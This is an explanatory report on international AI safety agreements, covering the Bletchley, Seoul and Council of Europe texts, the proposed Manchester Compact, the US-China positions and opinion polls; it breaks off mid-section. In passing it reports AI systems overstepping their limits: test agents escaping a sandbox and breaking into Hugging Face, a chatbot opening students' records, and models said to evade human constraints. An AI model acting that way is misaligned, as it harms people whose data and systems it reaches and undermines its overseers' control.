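# Can international AI safety agreements constrain fast developers and misuse? The public doubts and the evidence

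## The agreements that exist and what people doubt about them

An international AI safety agreement is any commitment between governments, or between governments and companies across borders, meant to reduce serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Governments and companies have made several since 2023, most of them voluntary, and Britain proposed another on 30 November 2026. Many people who want such rules doubt that they would work. They say that diplomats take years to agree on a text while developers release new AI models every few months, and that some country or company will cheat. They also say that nobody can recall a model once it is on the internet, and that criminals would ignore the rules.

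That doubt contains four claims, and each depends on different facts, so a person can accept one of them and reject the rest.

The complaint that agreements are too slow is an example of what legal scholars call the pacing problem, the tendency of technology to change faster than the law that governs it. Part of the delay is diplomatic, since every extra party is another government to persuade. Another part comes from waiting for evidence. The United Nations (2026) wrote in the preliminary report of its scientific panel on AI, released in July, that governments need solid evidence to regulate AI well but may lose the chance to act while they wait for it.

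Other doubters expect rivals to defect, which means breaking an agreement, or staying outside it, to gain an advantage over those who keep it. They worry mainly about frontier developers, the companies and state bodies that build AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. If one developer holds a model back for safety tests and its competitor does not, the competitor gains customers or an advantage for its government, and both know this before anyone signs. Arms control treaties often deal with this problem through verification, the ways parties check that the others are keeping the agreement. Much of the dispute about AI agreements is about whether anyone can verify a promise about work done inside data centres.

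An AI model is in practice a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, which the developer sets by training. The developer of a closed model keeps the file and gives users access only through its own service, where it can monitor or cut off use. An open-weight model is one whose file the developer publishes, so anyone can download, run and modify it. Once copies are on thousands of private computers, neither the developer nor any government can withdraw them.

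Finally, treaties create duties for states. Non-state actors are people or groups that do not act for a government, such as criminal gangs, terrorist groups and lone attackers. They are not parties to the treaties and have no reputation to lose by ignoring them.

The opposing view is that norms, meaning shared expectations about proper conduct, influence behaviour even where nobody can enforce them. On this view, most developers and governments are not determined to cheat. An engineer who wants to delay a risky release has a stronger case if the company has publicly promised to test first, and a parliament drafting its first AI law can borrow definitions that other countries already accept. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, made a modest version of this argument when he presented his proposal to a parliamentary committee. *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) contains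 the transcript, in which he hopes for a conversation about global guardrails "because then we are all talking the same language".

### Legal force and the meanings of "constrain"

A binding agreement is a treaty that creates duties under international law for the states that ratify it. A state first signs the treaty, which is mostly a statement of intent. It later ratifies the treaty, formally accepting it as law, usually after a vote in the national parliament. Between signing and ratifying, the state is required to do little more than avoid undermining the treaty's purpose, and many treaties have no effect until a set number of states have ratified them. A voluntary commitment is a public promise with no legal penalty for breaking it.

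In practice, binding and voluntary agreements differ less than these definitions suggest. No world police force acts against a state that breaks a treaty, so pressure has to come from the other parties, courts that the state has accepted, trade or publicity. Treaties reach companies mainly through national law, which domestic regulators enforce, and a voluntary promise can become binding in the same way if legislators later write it into a statute. A binding agreement therefore shows who has accepted a legal duty, but not whether anyone checks compliance or what happens to violators.

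The word "constrain" is ambiguous too. It can mean to stop a dangerous activity, slow it, make it harder or make it visible. For example, an agreement could address a hypothetical model that can find and exploit software flaws without human help. It would stop the danger if no developer anywhere built or released such a model. It would slow the danger if developers had to test for this ability before release, giving software makers time to repair the flaws. Misuse would become harder if model providers and cloud companies had to check their customers, because attackers would then need stolen accounts or private hardware. If developers had to report the ability and any incidents to governments, the danger would be visible even if the release went ahead.

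A doubt can be right about one of these meanings and wrong about another. No agreement can stop people from copying an open-weight model that is already public. But a rule about testing before publication applies while only the developer has the file, so it could delay or prevent the next release. A ransomware gang will not obey a treaty, but it may depend on a chokepoint, a step that many users need and few suppliers control. Rented computing power is a possible example. A rule that binds the suppliers raises the gang's costs without its consent.

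How useful this is depends on the harm. In fraud or routine hacking, the damage adds up over thousands of attempts, so anything that makes each attempt harder lowers the total. If a single success could kill very many people, as with an engineered pathogen, a rule that deters nine attackers in ten may still leave an unacceptable risk. People who disagree about whether agreements work may be thinking of different harms.

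### What governments and companies have agreed so far

The table gives the position at the beginning of December 2026.

| Instrument | Date | Parties | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | 28 countries and the European Union (EU); New Zealand joined in 2024 | None |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments (Seoul) | May 2024 | 16 companies at the launch | None |
| Council of Europe convention on AI | Adopted May 2024 | 20 states and the EU have signed; only the EU has ratified | Binding on parties once in force; not yet in force |
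| United Nations scientific panel and Global Dialogue | Created August 2025 | 40 experts on the panel; all member states may join the Dialogue | Advisory |
| New Delhi Declaration | February 2026 | More than 90 countries and organisations | None |
| Manchester Compact | Proposed November 2026 | Not settled | Not settled |

The series began with the first AI Safety Summit, which Britain hosted at Bletchley Park. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), participants including the United States and China accepted that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether intended or not. They defined frontier AI by comparison with the most advanced models of the day and set no technical threshold, so the term stays usable as models improve, but there is no test for whether a particular model falls under it.

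The governments at Bletchley then agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to each write their own risk-based policies, which they acknowledged might differ from country to country. They asked developers for "context-appropriate transparency". The declaration contains no deadline for any of this and no procedure for checking that it happens. Its value is political, because the United States and China signed the same description of the danger.

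On the summit's second day, a smaller group that did not include China discussed testing models. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries and the EU as members, along with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework stating what level of severe risk it would consider intolerable and how it would stay below that level, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not. Of all the texts in the table, this one comes closest to a promise to stop. But each company sets its own threshold and judges whether its models have crossed it, and a company that breaks its word, as some critics say several have, faces embarrassment but no legal penalty. At the same summit,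 ten governments and the EU agreed to form a network of AI safety institutes, state-backed bodies that evaluate advanced models.

The later summits drew more governments and focused less on safety. In Paris, in February 2025, the United States and Britain declined to sign the closing statement. Both endorsed the declaration in New Delhi a year later. *AI Impact Summit 2026* (Bhavsar, 2026) reports that 88 countries and international organisations had endorsed it by the close of the summit, while CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* (2026) puts the number above 90. Secure and trusted systems are one of the declaration's seven themes, which also include wider access to AI resources, economic growth and social empowerment. The declaration was easy to support because it required nothing of its endorsers. The official text, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs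 (2026), refers to "voluntary and non-binding guidelines and principles".

The only treaty on the list is a framework convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which the Council of Europe adopted on 17 May 2024. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 European states, separate from the EU. CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024) reports that the convention covers AI systems from design to decommissioning and that countries outside Europe may join. The convention aims to protect rights and democratic institutions, which overlaps only partly with the catastrophic risks that worried the governments at Bletchley, and states need not apply it to their national security activities.

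The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, followed by a three-month waiting period. Its only ratification so far is the EU's, which the Council of Europe (2026) announced on 15 May 2026. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* page showed no others in late October, and there was no sign of another by early December. Britain, the United States, Japan and Canada have signed but not ratified, and China has not signed. The EU is not a member state of the Council, so at least three of the four missing ratifications must come from countries that are. Had all four arrived on 5 December 2026, the convention would have entered into force on 1 April 2027, nearly three years after its adoption.

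The convention also lets its parties choose how to deal with private companies, which build most frontier models. In declarations recorded in the Dutch Treaty Database, the EU and Norway undertook to apply the convention's principles and obligations to private actors, while Ukraine promised "other appropriate measures". The EU said it would do this through its AI Act, but it has since postponed some of the Act's duties.

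The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), a resolution of 26 August, set up a scientific panel to inform governments and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance where they can talk. The panel has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity for three years. It writes one summary report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The Dialogue lasts no more than two days, and its co-chairs write a summary. Neither body may deal with military AI.

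The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. *Global Dialogue addresses AI risks and disparities*, an account by the UN telecommunications agency (ITU), describes discussions of safety, human rights and unequal access to AI, and mentions no binding decision. The second meeting will be in New York in May 2027, according to Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. Its co-chairs have a somewhat stronger mandate, since they must consult governments and seek "common understandings" on priorities. The General Assembly may then reconsider whether to continue the panel and the Dialogue.

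The United States, the country that matters most to this arrangement, opposed it even though it is only advisory. The Associated Press' *UN approves science panel on AI impact* reports that the General Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Russia and China in favour. The American delegate Lauren Lovelace told the Assembly, "We will not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian regimes may influence. Lovelace added that the Trump administration would support cooperation among like-minded nations, so the objection was to the United Nations as the forum rather than to every agreement.

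At the start of December 2026, none of these agreements imposed a legal duty concerning AI on any state or gave an outsider the right to inspect a frontier developer.

### The Manchester Compact proposal

Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, the group of major economies that includes the United States, China and India, for 2027 and will hold the summit in Manchester (IBTimes UK, *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*, 2026). Burnham had already said in September that he would use the presidency to seek a global AI agreement, with Britain as an honest broker (Stanciuc, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, 2026). On 30 November he named and outlined the plan before the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs that questions the prime minister.

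Burnham said the advice from the AI Security Institute, the British state body that tests advanced models, had changed in between. In a letter that Burnham read to the committee and Byrne reproduced in part, the Institute told him that AI companies now use AI to build their next models and that this appears to accelerate the work. It believed that AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them, but remained "highly uncertain". It also saw "significant limitations" in current safety methods, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

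In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Burnham called for international agreement on four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open with governments and the public about the risks they know of, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
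- AI serves good purposes, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Openness and incident reports would mainly make dangers visible. Independent checks would go further by providing a form of verification, which the existing instruments lack. Burnham told the committee that the experts might even work inside the laboratories. The demand for human control could be the most far-reaching. Read strictly, it would require a company to stop work on a self-improving system unless the company could show that people remained in charge. Burnham did not draw that conclusion, and the announcement gives no measure of whether a developer had kept control.

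The Prime Minister's Office also left open whether the Compact would be binding and whether companies would sign alongside governments. Its text does not say who would appoint the independent experts, whether an American or Chinese developer would have to admit foreign ones, or what would follow if they found a failure. It does not mention open-weight models. Burnham came closer to the subject in the committee room, where he wanted developers to "concentrate these models in the hands of good actors", an aim that is hard to reconcile with publishing the weights of a dangerous model.

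The AI Security Institute has promised to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, where Britain receives the presidency, so some answers may come soon. Burnham described the guardrails as "the start of a conversation". Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the British government intends to seek international agreement before it introduces its own AI law. A stalled negotiation could therefore delay domestic rules too. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of reporting by Politico, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions and a very tight timetable among the obstacles.

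The G20 limits what the Compact can be, because its leaders work by consensus and their declarations are political statements without the force of law. A binding version would need a separate treaty, which countries would have to sign and ratify. The Council of Europe's convention has already spent more than two years in that process.

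## How the doubt is argued in public

Andy Burnham, a head of government, was one of the first people to voice a doubt about the Manchester Compact, though he wants an agreement. His doubt is about the pacing problem. On the day he outlined the plan, he admitted that the world could not wait to act until the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027. The Straits Times also reports that he said there were more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined.

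### Reactions to the Manchester Compact

Early commentators wrote more about whether Burnham could get the Compact than about whether he should want it. In *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, published in the magazine The Week, Barker (2026) suggested that the prime minister's timetable "could shift dramatically", judging by his first four months in office. Barker also noted that Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, had that morning advised people to open a second bank account "to add a bit of resilience" against cyberattacks, a precaution that is useful within days and doesn't depend on what the G20 decides next year.

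*How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026), from Chatham House, the London institute for international affairs, supports seeking an agreement. It argues that Britain can lead on guardrails against losing control of AI but needs the United States and China on board. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, had pointed out in July, when Burnham took office, that a few companies in those two countries do most of the advanced development and that it is unclear on what terms Britain will have access to the results. An agreement without the two countries would mainly bind governments that have little frontier AI to restrain.

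Other critics focus on Britain's domestic policy. At the Labour Party conference in September, before the Compact had a name, Burnham promised a "new global code" while Narayan resisted a national law, saying he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports Narayan's argument that Britain has in effect already banned superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more capable than people. He said that the country lacks the power and data centres to build one, and that copyright law makes it illegal to train a frontier language model there. John Buyers, a technology lawyer, replied that the minister was "overstating the position under English law". A developer that trains on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit from the owners, which is different from a ban. The government can therefore be accused of preferring declarations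 to rules, because it asks others to accept guardrails while relying on copyright law for its own.

Narendra Modi, the Indian prime minister, called for "a global compact on AI" at the G20 summit in Johannesburg in November 2025, despite what Bhaumik, in the Deccan Herald, described as strong American opposition to international oversight. According to the Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance*, the leaders adopted a declaration that treated AI mainly as a tool for development, and the United States took no part. The article presents this as a sign that America risked being left out. A doubter could instead conclude that the G20 agrees easily on AI when the leading AI power is absent.

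Turobov (2025) offers more hopeful evidence. He analysed 71 official G20 documents from 2016 to 2024 and found no language of competition, race or rivalry in their passages on AI governance. He infers that the supposed AI race need not follow the logic of great-power competition. But governments write these documents by consensus and tend to remove whatever one of them disputes, so the documents are better evidence of what rivals can sign together than of how they behave afterwards.

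Earlier summits drew different complaints. PoliticsHome's *AI Summit’s Bletchley Declaration does little to address tech harms* objected in 2023 that governments were preparing for catastrophe while neglecting the harm technology was already doing. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reports that the British government cited national security and "global governance" to explain its refusal to sign the Paris statement in February 2025. The fact-checking charity Full Fact criticised the refusal in a press release, *UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility* (2025). Britain is now asking other countries for signatures less than two years after that refusal, although under a different prime minister.

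A few days of commentary can show which arguments people are making and who makes them, but not how many people agree. Politicians, think tanks and columnists have platforms that most people lack, and editors look for conflict. The same article also appears in many places. The Straits Times printed a report by the Reuters news agency, for example, and a member of Free Republic, a conservative American forum, posted part of a Wall Street Journal article for discussion. Counting such pages would partly measure how widely news agencies sell their work. To learn what the public thinks, researchers have to survey a properly drawn sample.

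### Trump's objection

President Donald Trump argued against slowing down before the Compact existed, but his argument bears directly on the condition that Chatham House set. He made it most fully in September 2026, after a week of warnings from people in the AI industry. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had resigned with a widely shared warning that AI could end the world if it grew out of control. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the industry should slow down so that safety measures could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported a coordinated slowdown the same day, according to *Trump Sees Race Against China as Key Issue on AI Regulation* (Romoser, McGraw and Ramkumar, 2026), the article that the Free Republic member posted.

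Trump replied the next day that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". He accepted the need for some regulation but did not say what it should be, according to *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026). He blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen".

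Two weeks later, just after a three-day summit with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, he told reporters more bluntly that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes". He compared fears about AI to global warming, which he has called a hoax. He also ruled out working with China on the technology, saying, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." These remarks come from ChinaTechNews' *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026), a copy of an Al Jazeera report.

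Trump claims both that the danger is not real and that America would lose its lead. People who take the danger seriously may still believe the second claim. Suppose that American developers are six months ahead and stop work for six months. They lose their lead if Chinese developers carry on, but if both sides stop, they are still six months ahead at the end, at least on paper. Trump's argument is therefore strongest against a slowdown by one country, whereas Amodei and the others had asked for a coordinated one.

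The argument still has some force even in that case. The country that is behind could use the pause to build chip factories and power stations that the agreement does not cover, or it could cheat. The leader also has more to lose from any freeze, because it gives up the chance to extend its lead. How much these points matter depends largely on verification.

Trump has agreed to more with Xi than his remarks suggest. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) appeared on the same day as his refusal to put on the brakes. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump again warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control. Yet a day later Trump said that the two had agreed to "do some joint guardrails". In *Trump on superintelligence*,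 a post on the online forum LessWrong, jacquesthibs (2026) collects the statements from that meeting and points out that China's own record is short and gives little more detail.

The clearest result concerned weapons. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The United Nations panel and Dialogue are not allowed to discuss military AI. Trump's positions would be consistent if he objects to rules written by many countries but is willing to make narrow deals with the one rival he takes seriously. In that case, the Compact's chances may depend on whether Washington and Beijing reach their own agreement first.

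Trump's critics attack the idea of the race itself. Truthdig's *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026) argues that once the administration treats American technological primacy as a matter of national security, it can present any slowdown as strategically dangerous. *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026), a column on Common Dreams, another left-wing site, calls the race a nationalistic "myth". That goes too far, because Chinese companies are competing for some of the same capabilities that worry Burnham's advisers. The LessWrong post reports that Zhipu, the Chinese developer that signed the Seoul commitments, wants its next model to be "fully self-training". This does not prove that whoever reaches those capabilities first gains a lasting advantage.

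### The Qiushi essay and Chinese criticism of American pacts

Three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theoretical journal, published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"). In this essay, Qing Yuan (青原, 2026) warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals people did not intend and could even threaten human survival. Eleven days later, the journal's website repeated the warning in a short explainer, *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (求是网, 2026).

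According to the LessWrong post, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at Carnegie, considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The post also cautions that some readers may see the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. The warning takes up one sentence in a long text, and the author never proposes slowing down.

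Much of the rest resembles what a Western sceptic might write. Qing Yuan complains that a single technical standard often takes years to negotiate, while AI changes constantly. As an example, Qing Yuan writes that in 2026 a security flaw in a widely used open-source model harmed companies in dozens of countries, and that containing the damage took longer because governments had different rules on what to report and when. Qing Yuan also criticises the number of competing forums and the weak implementation of their agreements, and describes the usual outcome with a four-character phrase that means endless discussion without a decision.

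The author concludes from these complaints that countries should cooperate more, beginning with less sensitive subjects, such as disaster relief and disease monitoring, to build trust. They should work through the United Nations and the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China launched in Shanghai in 2026, and each state should remain free to choose how it regulates. That freedom would make an agreement easier to sign but a common safety standard harder to write, since any government could say that its national conditions required something weaker.

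The essay blames "individual countries", plainly meaning the United States, for export controls and exclusive clubs that have damaged trust. Chinese state media made the same complaint more sharply on 24 November, after the United States and nine other participants in the Pax Silica initiative signed a declaration on sensitive technologies and supply chains. Science and Technology Daily's *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation* calls Pax Silica's principles "feeble" beside the forces that tie the AI industry together across borders. It quotes an earlier assessment by the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, that the initiative still lacked "an implementation mechanism". Pax Silica is an agreement about control of the technology supply, not AI safety, but the objection about implementation also applies to the Bletchley Declaration, which China endorsed.

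### Futility, jeopardy and perversity

In *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), the economist Albert Hirschman traced three arguments that opponents of reform had used for two centuries, in attacks on the French Revolution, the extension of the vote and the welfare state. The futility argument holds that a reform will change nothing. The jeopardy argument holds that it will make people lose something they already value. The perversity argument holds that it will worsen the problem it was meant to solve.

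Anna August, who audits AI systems for a living, argues in *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI* (2026) that calls for a pause are futile. "No company or country can afford to stop first", she writes, so the pause will probably never come. The calls she lists include an appeal in July by the Vatican and more than 200 Nobel laureates for a global slowdown, and a request from over 1,000 employees of AI companies that the American government prepare a way to pause later. August does not say that these people are wrong about the danger.

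Trump's fear of losing the lead is a jeopardy argument. JD Vance, the American vice-president, made another at the Paris summit when he warned that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". Trump was worried about the industry's position relative to China, so an agreement that slowed America and China equally might answer his objection. It might not answer Vance's, because he was worried about the industry itself.

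The perversity argument most relevant to safety is that strict rules would push work towards less careful developers. Trump came close to it in Ireland when he suggested that winning would help to deal with the risks, which implies that a slower America would leave the world less safe. Strict rules would have this effect only if the work moved instead of stopping, and if the developers who took it over had enough chips, staff and money. Few places could absorb the work quickly if the United States and China both joined an agreement, but if only one joined, the other would be the obvious destination.

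Science and Technology Daily gives a past example, though it involves trade restrictions rather than safety rules. It cites an Associated Press report that American export controls helped China's chipmakers grow faster and weakened the American company Nvidia in the Chinese market. That side effect is real, but to judge whether the controls backfired, one would also have to know how much advanced computing power China would have today if it had been free to keep buying American chips.

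Putting an argument into one of these classes does not refute it. Hirschman accepted that some reforms fail or backfire, but complained that people use these arguments too readily. His scheme is useful mainly because each kind of argument needs different evidence. Testing a futility claim means checking whether behaviour changed after a rule. A jeopardy claim requires an estimate of what would be lost through delay, and a perversity claim requires evidence that the activity moved somewhere worse. Futility and perversity are also hard to reconcile, because a rule too weak to affect developers is too weak to drive them abroad.

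Hirschman found that reformers use stock arguments too, including the claim that an imminent danger makes action essential. Burnham's warning of a "tipping point" is an argument of this kind. The warning may still be correct, and the AI Security Institute's evidence for it deserves the same scrutiny as Trump's claim about China.

### What the doubters want instead

People who make the same argument can want opposite things. Some want no agreement, or at least no global one. Trump and his adviser David Sacks defend minimal regulation, but they still accept some deals, such as Pax Silica and the understandings with Xi.

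Others doubt the existing agreements because they want stronger ones. *Trump calls AI safety concerns a "hoax"* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that Amodei has asked for outside audits and coordinated international guardrails as well as a slowdown. *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules* (Constantin, 2026) reports similar calls for limits from the EU, American lawmakers and staff at AI companies. If such people tell a pollster that current agreements do not work, they mean nearly the opposite of what Trump would mean by the same answer.

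August is among those who prefer national rules. She wants governments to make developers register frontier models before deployment, report incidents by a legal deadline and admit independent auditors. Her view comes partly from her work for a university that hired her to review a chatbot, which was supposed to answer questions about the academic calendar but had begun opening students' personal records. The engineers fixed the fault but kept no official record of it because no rule required one.

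August also wants audits to cover testing, not just released products. She cites an incident in the summer of 2026 in which OpenAI's test agents escaped their restricted environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI staff had seen warning signs for weeks before outsiders learned of the incident. A country could adopt her three rules on its own, but it could enforce them only against developers within its reach. Governments could later write the rules into a treaty. The rules overlap considerably with the Compact's guardrails on openness and independent checks.

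Others trust technical defences. Narayan's second bank account is a very small example. Qing Yuan proposes larger ones: shared tools for tracing software flaws, detecting faked recordings and spotting risks early. Their great advantage over a treaty is that they work against attackers who have signed nothing. They help less against irreversible harm, and they do not by themselves stop a developer from losing control of its own system.

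Almost everyone in this debate has something to gain. Garekar (2026) reports in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that Trump has backed the data centre boom in an election year, and that his allies dismiss the company leaders' warnings as overblown or self-serving. The suspicion of self-interest is reasonable, because a coordinated slowdown could protect today's leading companies from newer rivals, and licensing or audit rules cost a large company proportionately less than a small one. But a slowdown would also delay products those companies have spent heavily to develop, which gives them a reason to oppose it.

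Burnham spoke to Amodei and Hassabis two days before he outlined the Compact, and his office said he planned to speak to Altman. He needs their cooperation, but early access also gives companies a chance to shape the rules they will have to follow. Britain would gain influence from hosting an agreement, as China would from a larger role for an organisation based in Shanghai. Compulsory audits would bring August more work. These interests don't make anyone's claims false, and some of the claims are easy to check without trusting the speaker. For instance, a company that says it wants outside audits can let auditors into its test systems before any treaty requires it.

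## What opinion surveys show

Polls about AI often fail to distinguish four attitudes: wanting governments to control the technology, wanting them to do it together, trusting the governments and companies involved, and expecting an agreement to work. Someone who wants a treaty with China but assumes China would break it would look like a supporter in one poll and a doubter in another.

Pollsters have often asked about control, less often about coordination and trust, and hardly ever about whether an agreement would work. Most of their surveys cover only Americans, and they were done before Burnham named the Manchester Compact.

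### Support for controlling AI

Large majorities of Americans want limits on AI. AP-NORC (2026), a polling centre shared by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, interviewed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September 2026, with a margin of sampling error of 2.9 percentage points. In that poll, 64% thought AI was developing too fast (Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026), and eight in ten thought the government should make it a priority to keep AI under human control (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). Burnham's guardrails begin with much the same demand.

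Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 86% of American adults would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", while 9% were opposed. Given four possible speeds for American companies, 47% chose slowing down and 30% chose stopping work on powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), from the same month, also found that Americans wanted to slow development but not to stop it.

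These questions were about what American companies and the American government should do. Someone who wants strict national rules may welcome a treaty or see it as a loss of sovereignty, so support for domestic controls cannot be used to measure support for an international agreement.

The support may also be shallow. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters, taken between 29 May and 3 June 2026, in which 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. The title overstates this result. Someone may care about extinction and still put the cost of living first because it is more immediate, or because they doubt that any politician could do much about AI. Either way, a government that lets negotiations fail probably won't lose many votes over it.

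### Support for working with other countries

Support is much lower when the question mentions other countries. Fox News (2026) surveyed 1,002 registered voters from 15 to 18 May 2026, with a margin of error of 3 points. In that poll, 80% said regulation should put protecting the public before promoting innovation. But only 51% said the United States should coordinate with other countries, while 49% said it should act independently, which is a statistical tie.

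The parties largely agreed on protecting the public but not on coordinating with other countries. Among Republicans, 77% prioritized protecting the public, but six in ten wanted the United States to act alone. Six in ten Democrats wanted coordination, and independents split evenly. Many Republicans therefore want safety rules if the United States sets its own. Respondents also had to choose between acting alone and coordinating, but a government can do both by passing a national law this year and negotiating a treaty afterwards.

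Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, used a different method, a conjoint experiment, and reached a similar result for the United States. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Each respondent compared pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing and war. The proposals varied in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. The researchers used people's choices to estimate how much each feature mattered on its own.

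Across the seven countries, people chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. They also preferred international rules to national ones, but that gap was about a quarter as large. The preference for international rules was clear in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain. China and the United States are the two countries whose participation matters most to an agreement, but Chinese respondents preferred national regulation and Americans had no clear preference.

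This kind of experiment records people's choices but not their reasons. Some Chinese respondents may have rejected international rules on principle, while others may have expected foreign governments to ignore them. The second group's doubts about compliance would appear in the results as a preference for national rules.

A study from RAND, an American research organisation, gives a more favourable picture of international bodies. For *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) asked 2,000 American adults in March and April 2025 whom they would trust most to run AI systems as these became more capable. The options were the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, no oversight or "none of the above".

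"None of the above" was the most common single answer. Among people who chose something else, more than half picked one of the two kinds of partnership. Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as having no opinion, which is reasonable because the list had no "don't know" option. But people who distrusted every institution on the list would also have picked that answer. The question asked who should run powerful AI systems, and a person could trust a multinational laboratory to do that without wanting a treaty that restrains American companies.

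The study also tested how people's worries affected their choices. Respondents rated the importance of monitoring advanced AI on a ten-point scale, and each extra point multiplied the estimated odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "none of the above" by about 1.23. Each extra point of concern about Chinese leadership in AI multiplied the estimated odds of choosing the US government by about 1.14. Sargent and colleagues suggest that competitive tensions may have to ease before Americans accept oversight by institutions outside the United States. Their estimates only weakly support this, because concern about China had no clear effect on the odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "none of the above".

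### Falling behind China

Trump objects that a slower America would lose its lead to China. In a Fox News poll of registered voters published on 18 December 2025, two in ten preferred rapid AI development to stay ahead of countries like China, and eight in ten preferred a careful approach (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*).

The polling company Change Research made the possible loss more explicit in its survey of 2,702 registered voters between 3 and 7 April 2026. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority preferred stricter rules even if these might give China the lead, and that more Republicans agreed than disagreed. In the company's March 2025 survey of 2,299 registered voters, a majority also supported keeping America's lead and slowing China's progress.

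Gallup's poll also suggests that most Americans want their country to lead in AI but would accept some risk of losing that lead for the sake of safety. In the poll, 79% thought it important for their country to have more advanced AI than others, but only 9% wanted the government to develop AI as fast as possible if that meant weaker rules on safety and data security.

These questions describe restraint by the United States alone, so they do not measure support for the coordinated slowdown that Amodei and others proposed. But a voter who expects China to cheat would see little difference between a coordinated slowdown and a unilateral one. The polls therefore show how many people would accept falling behind China if an agreement failed, but not how many expect it to fail.

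Many Americans also disagree with Trump's premise that their country is ahead. Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 adults between 22 and 28 June 2026 for *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026). Of these, 36% thought China was more advanced in AI, 12% thought the United States was, 18% thought they were about equal, and 33% were unsure. People who believe China already leads may interpret a question about losing the lead differently from Trump. They may also worry that a freeze would make China's advantage permanent.

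### A treaty against autonomous weapons

The most careful survey of opinion on a treaty is about lethal autonomous weapons, which can use AI to fire on targets without human control. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation surveyed 1,202 American adults between 30 July and 7 August 2025. It gave them a briefing and arguments for and against a ban before asking for their view. Experts from each side had reviewed the material for accuracy and balance.

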